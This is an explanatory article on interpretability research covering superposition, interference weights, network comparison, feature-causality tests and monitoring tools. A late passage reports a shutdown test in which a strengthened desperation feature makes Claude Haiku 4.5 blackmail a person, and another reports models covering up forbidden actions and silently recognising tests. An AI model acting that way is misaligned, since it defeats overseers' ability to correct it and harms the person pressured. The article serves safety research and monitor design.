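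Testing every weight is impractical in a large model. Ten million features have 10¹⁴ possible connections between them, and Anthropic already trains dictionaries with tens of millions of features. Olah and colleagues therefore tried criteria that take less compute, such as a weight's size, its average effect on real inputs, and how often it has any effect. These criteria looked much more promising when the team judged them by how much the selected weights reduced the loss rather than by the share of real weights they found, because missing an unimportant weight does little harm.

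Compressed sensing may not recover the original weights, because it requires the stored weights to be a linear function of them. Suppose two features share a dimension in opposite directions, and a circuit has to double both. A single weight of 2 does this, whereas adding the weights of two separate doubling circuits would give 4.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem of interference weights by studying one input at a time, because an inactive feature has no effect through its weights. Attribution graphs do this by showing how the features active on an input influence one another and the output. Olah and colleagues say they developed attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. However, a graph for one input doesn't show what the network would do on another. To know that, we need the weights between all the features.

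They aren't fully convinced, but they think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when studying alignment, since these weights don't help the network. Interference weights still affect the output and may be one cause of adversarial examples. To show that no input makes a model behave in a certain way, we would therefore have to account for them.

### Comparing two networks

Superposition also complicates comparisons between networks. In representational similarity analysis, researchers give two networks the same inputs, calculate how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs, and correlate the two lists of similarities. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result depends on how each network arranges its features as well as on which features it has.

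They assume that activations are a linear function of uncorrelated features with equal variance. Let Gₐ = WₐᵀWₐ be the matrix of all inner products between feature directions in network a, and G_b the same for network b. With many inputs, the RSA score approaches

Tr(Gₐ G_b) / √(Tr(Gₐ²) Tr(G_b²)),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is the cosine similarity between the two matrices of overlaps. Another common measure, linear centered kernel alignment, has the same limit.

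If both networks represent the same n features in m dimensions along independent random directions, the score is about m/(m + n + 1), or roughly m/n when m is much smaller than n. Two networks with the same 1,000 features and 100 neurons each would score about 0.09. A decoder may still be able to recover the same features from both, so a low score doesn't mean that they have lost different information.

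The scores can even be higher for networks that share fewer features. Suppose two other networks have 500 neurons and 1,000 features each, but share only half of those features. The same calculation gives them a score of about 0.17, nearly twice that of the two networks with identical features. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations.

Independent random directions are an unfavourable case. If two networks arrange their features in the same way, up to a rotation, their overlap matrices are equal and the score is 1. In the experiments on class directions described earlier, correlations in the data made separately trained networks arrange their features more alike, so real networks may lose less similarity than the formula predicts.

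Liu and colleagues suggest comparing recovered features instead of raw activations. In simulations with known features, autoencoders trained only on the activations restored much of the lost similarity. But these autoencoders had exactly as many latents as features, which nobody can arrange for a language model. The comparison also used linear regression, which can undo many kinds of mixing among latents, so a high score doesn't show that single latents match single features.

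They then compared pairs of image models, including DINO and CLIP. For most pairs and layers, one model's latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. Superposition would produce this result, but a simpler explanation is that the latents outnumbered the activations two to one and their training explicitly rewarded predicting the other model's activations.

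### From readable to used

Researchers can make claims of very different strength about the same feature. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, each needing its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about the feature | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess made without the activations |
| The feature is accessible | A decoder of a stated type recovers its value to a stated accuracy |
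| The direction is the network's own | The method recovers the true directions, up to order, sign and scale |
| A reconstruction can replace the activations | The network behaves the same when it receives the reconstruction |
| The network uses the feature | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the proposed pathway |
| The explanation describes the mechanism | It correctly predicts the effects of changes that researchers didn't use to develop it |

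A claim in the table doesn't imply the ones above it. The soft-frozen autoencoders did well on the fourth test with directions that training had barely changed. Similarly, a vector can change a model's behaviour even if it mixes several features, as with the French reading direction that also removes dates.

Looking at which features are active isn't enough to tell which ones affect a model's answer. In an example from May 2026, Anthropic researchers asked a Claude model for the colour of grass. Two features related to green were active on the same word of the question, had similar strongest examples, and directly promoted similar output words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

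The virtual weights from each feature to later features suggested why. The feature whose suppression changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to features for hex codes, which represent colours as numbers in computer code. The researchers therefore predicted that suppressing the second feature would affect the answer to a question about hex codes. When they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). They had ranked the connections using data on which features are active together, to reduce the effect of interference weights.

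They then tested this method on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group affected the answer to a given question, and a language model ranked the features by how likely they were to affect it. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the correct feature first, and 0.5 is chance. The model scored 0.457 when given only each feature's strongest examples, 0.381 when also given the connections to later features, and 0.355 when the words each feature directly promotes were added. Descriptions based on the strongest examples, which researchers usually rely on, were therefore little better than guessing, and the connections helped only modestly.

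The distinction can matter for safety. In a test scenario, an AI assistant can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to take part. The researchers found several features related to desperation, but only one of them made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened. That feature was connected to features for acting on desperation, while most of the others were connected to features for discussing it. A monitor that watched every desperation feature could raise an alarm when the model was only reading or writing about desperation.

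### From listing every feature to monitoring

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues hoped that solving superposition would let researchers list all of a network's features and so rule out harmful behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on understanding networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now concentrates on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe what models are thinking at different levels of abstraction. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

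Lindsey also gives reasons that have little to do with superposition. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less about what they are doing. Models have also exploited real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. A tool can help with such questions without a complete list of features. For example, researchers can use known examples of a behaviour to test whether a monitor detects it, although this wouldn't show that the monitor catches behaviours nobody thought to test.

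Some newer tools produce text descriptions of activations instead of feature directions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation vector and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. As with sparse autoencoders, training rewards good reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. According to Lindsey, translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic's monitors already build on such tools, but the tools aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

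Other researchers have returned to single neurons. A neuron's input and output weights are its reading and writing directions, so researchers can get both without training an autoencoder. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons in openly available language models by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

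Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes further and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that architectural problems and weak interpretability tools explain the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 better than superposition does. Cammarata had helped propose the superposition explanation in 2020. With later improvements to the architecture but the same model size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. If this holds more widely, researchers could start from a network's own neurons instead of estimating its features with a second model. But interpretable neurons wouldn't rule out superposition, because a layer can also represent features along overlapping combinations of neurons.
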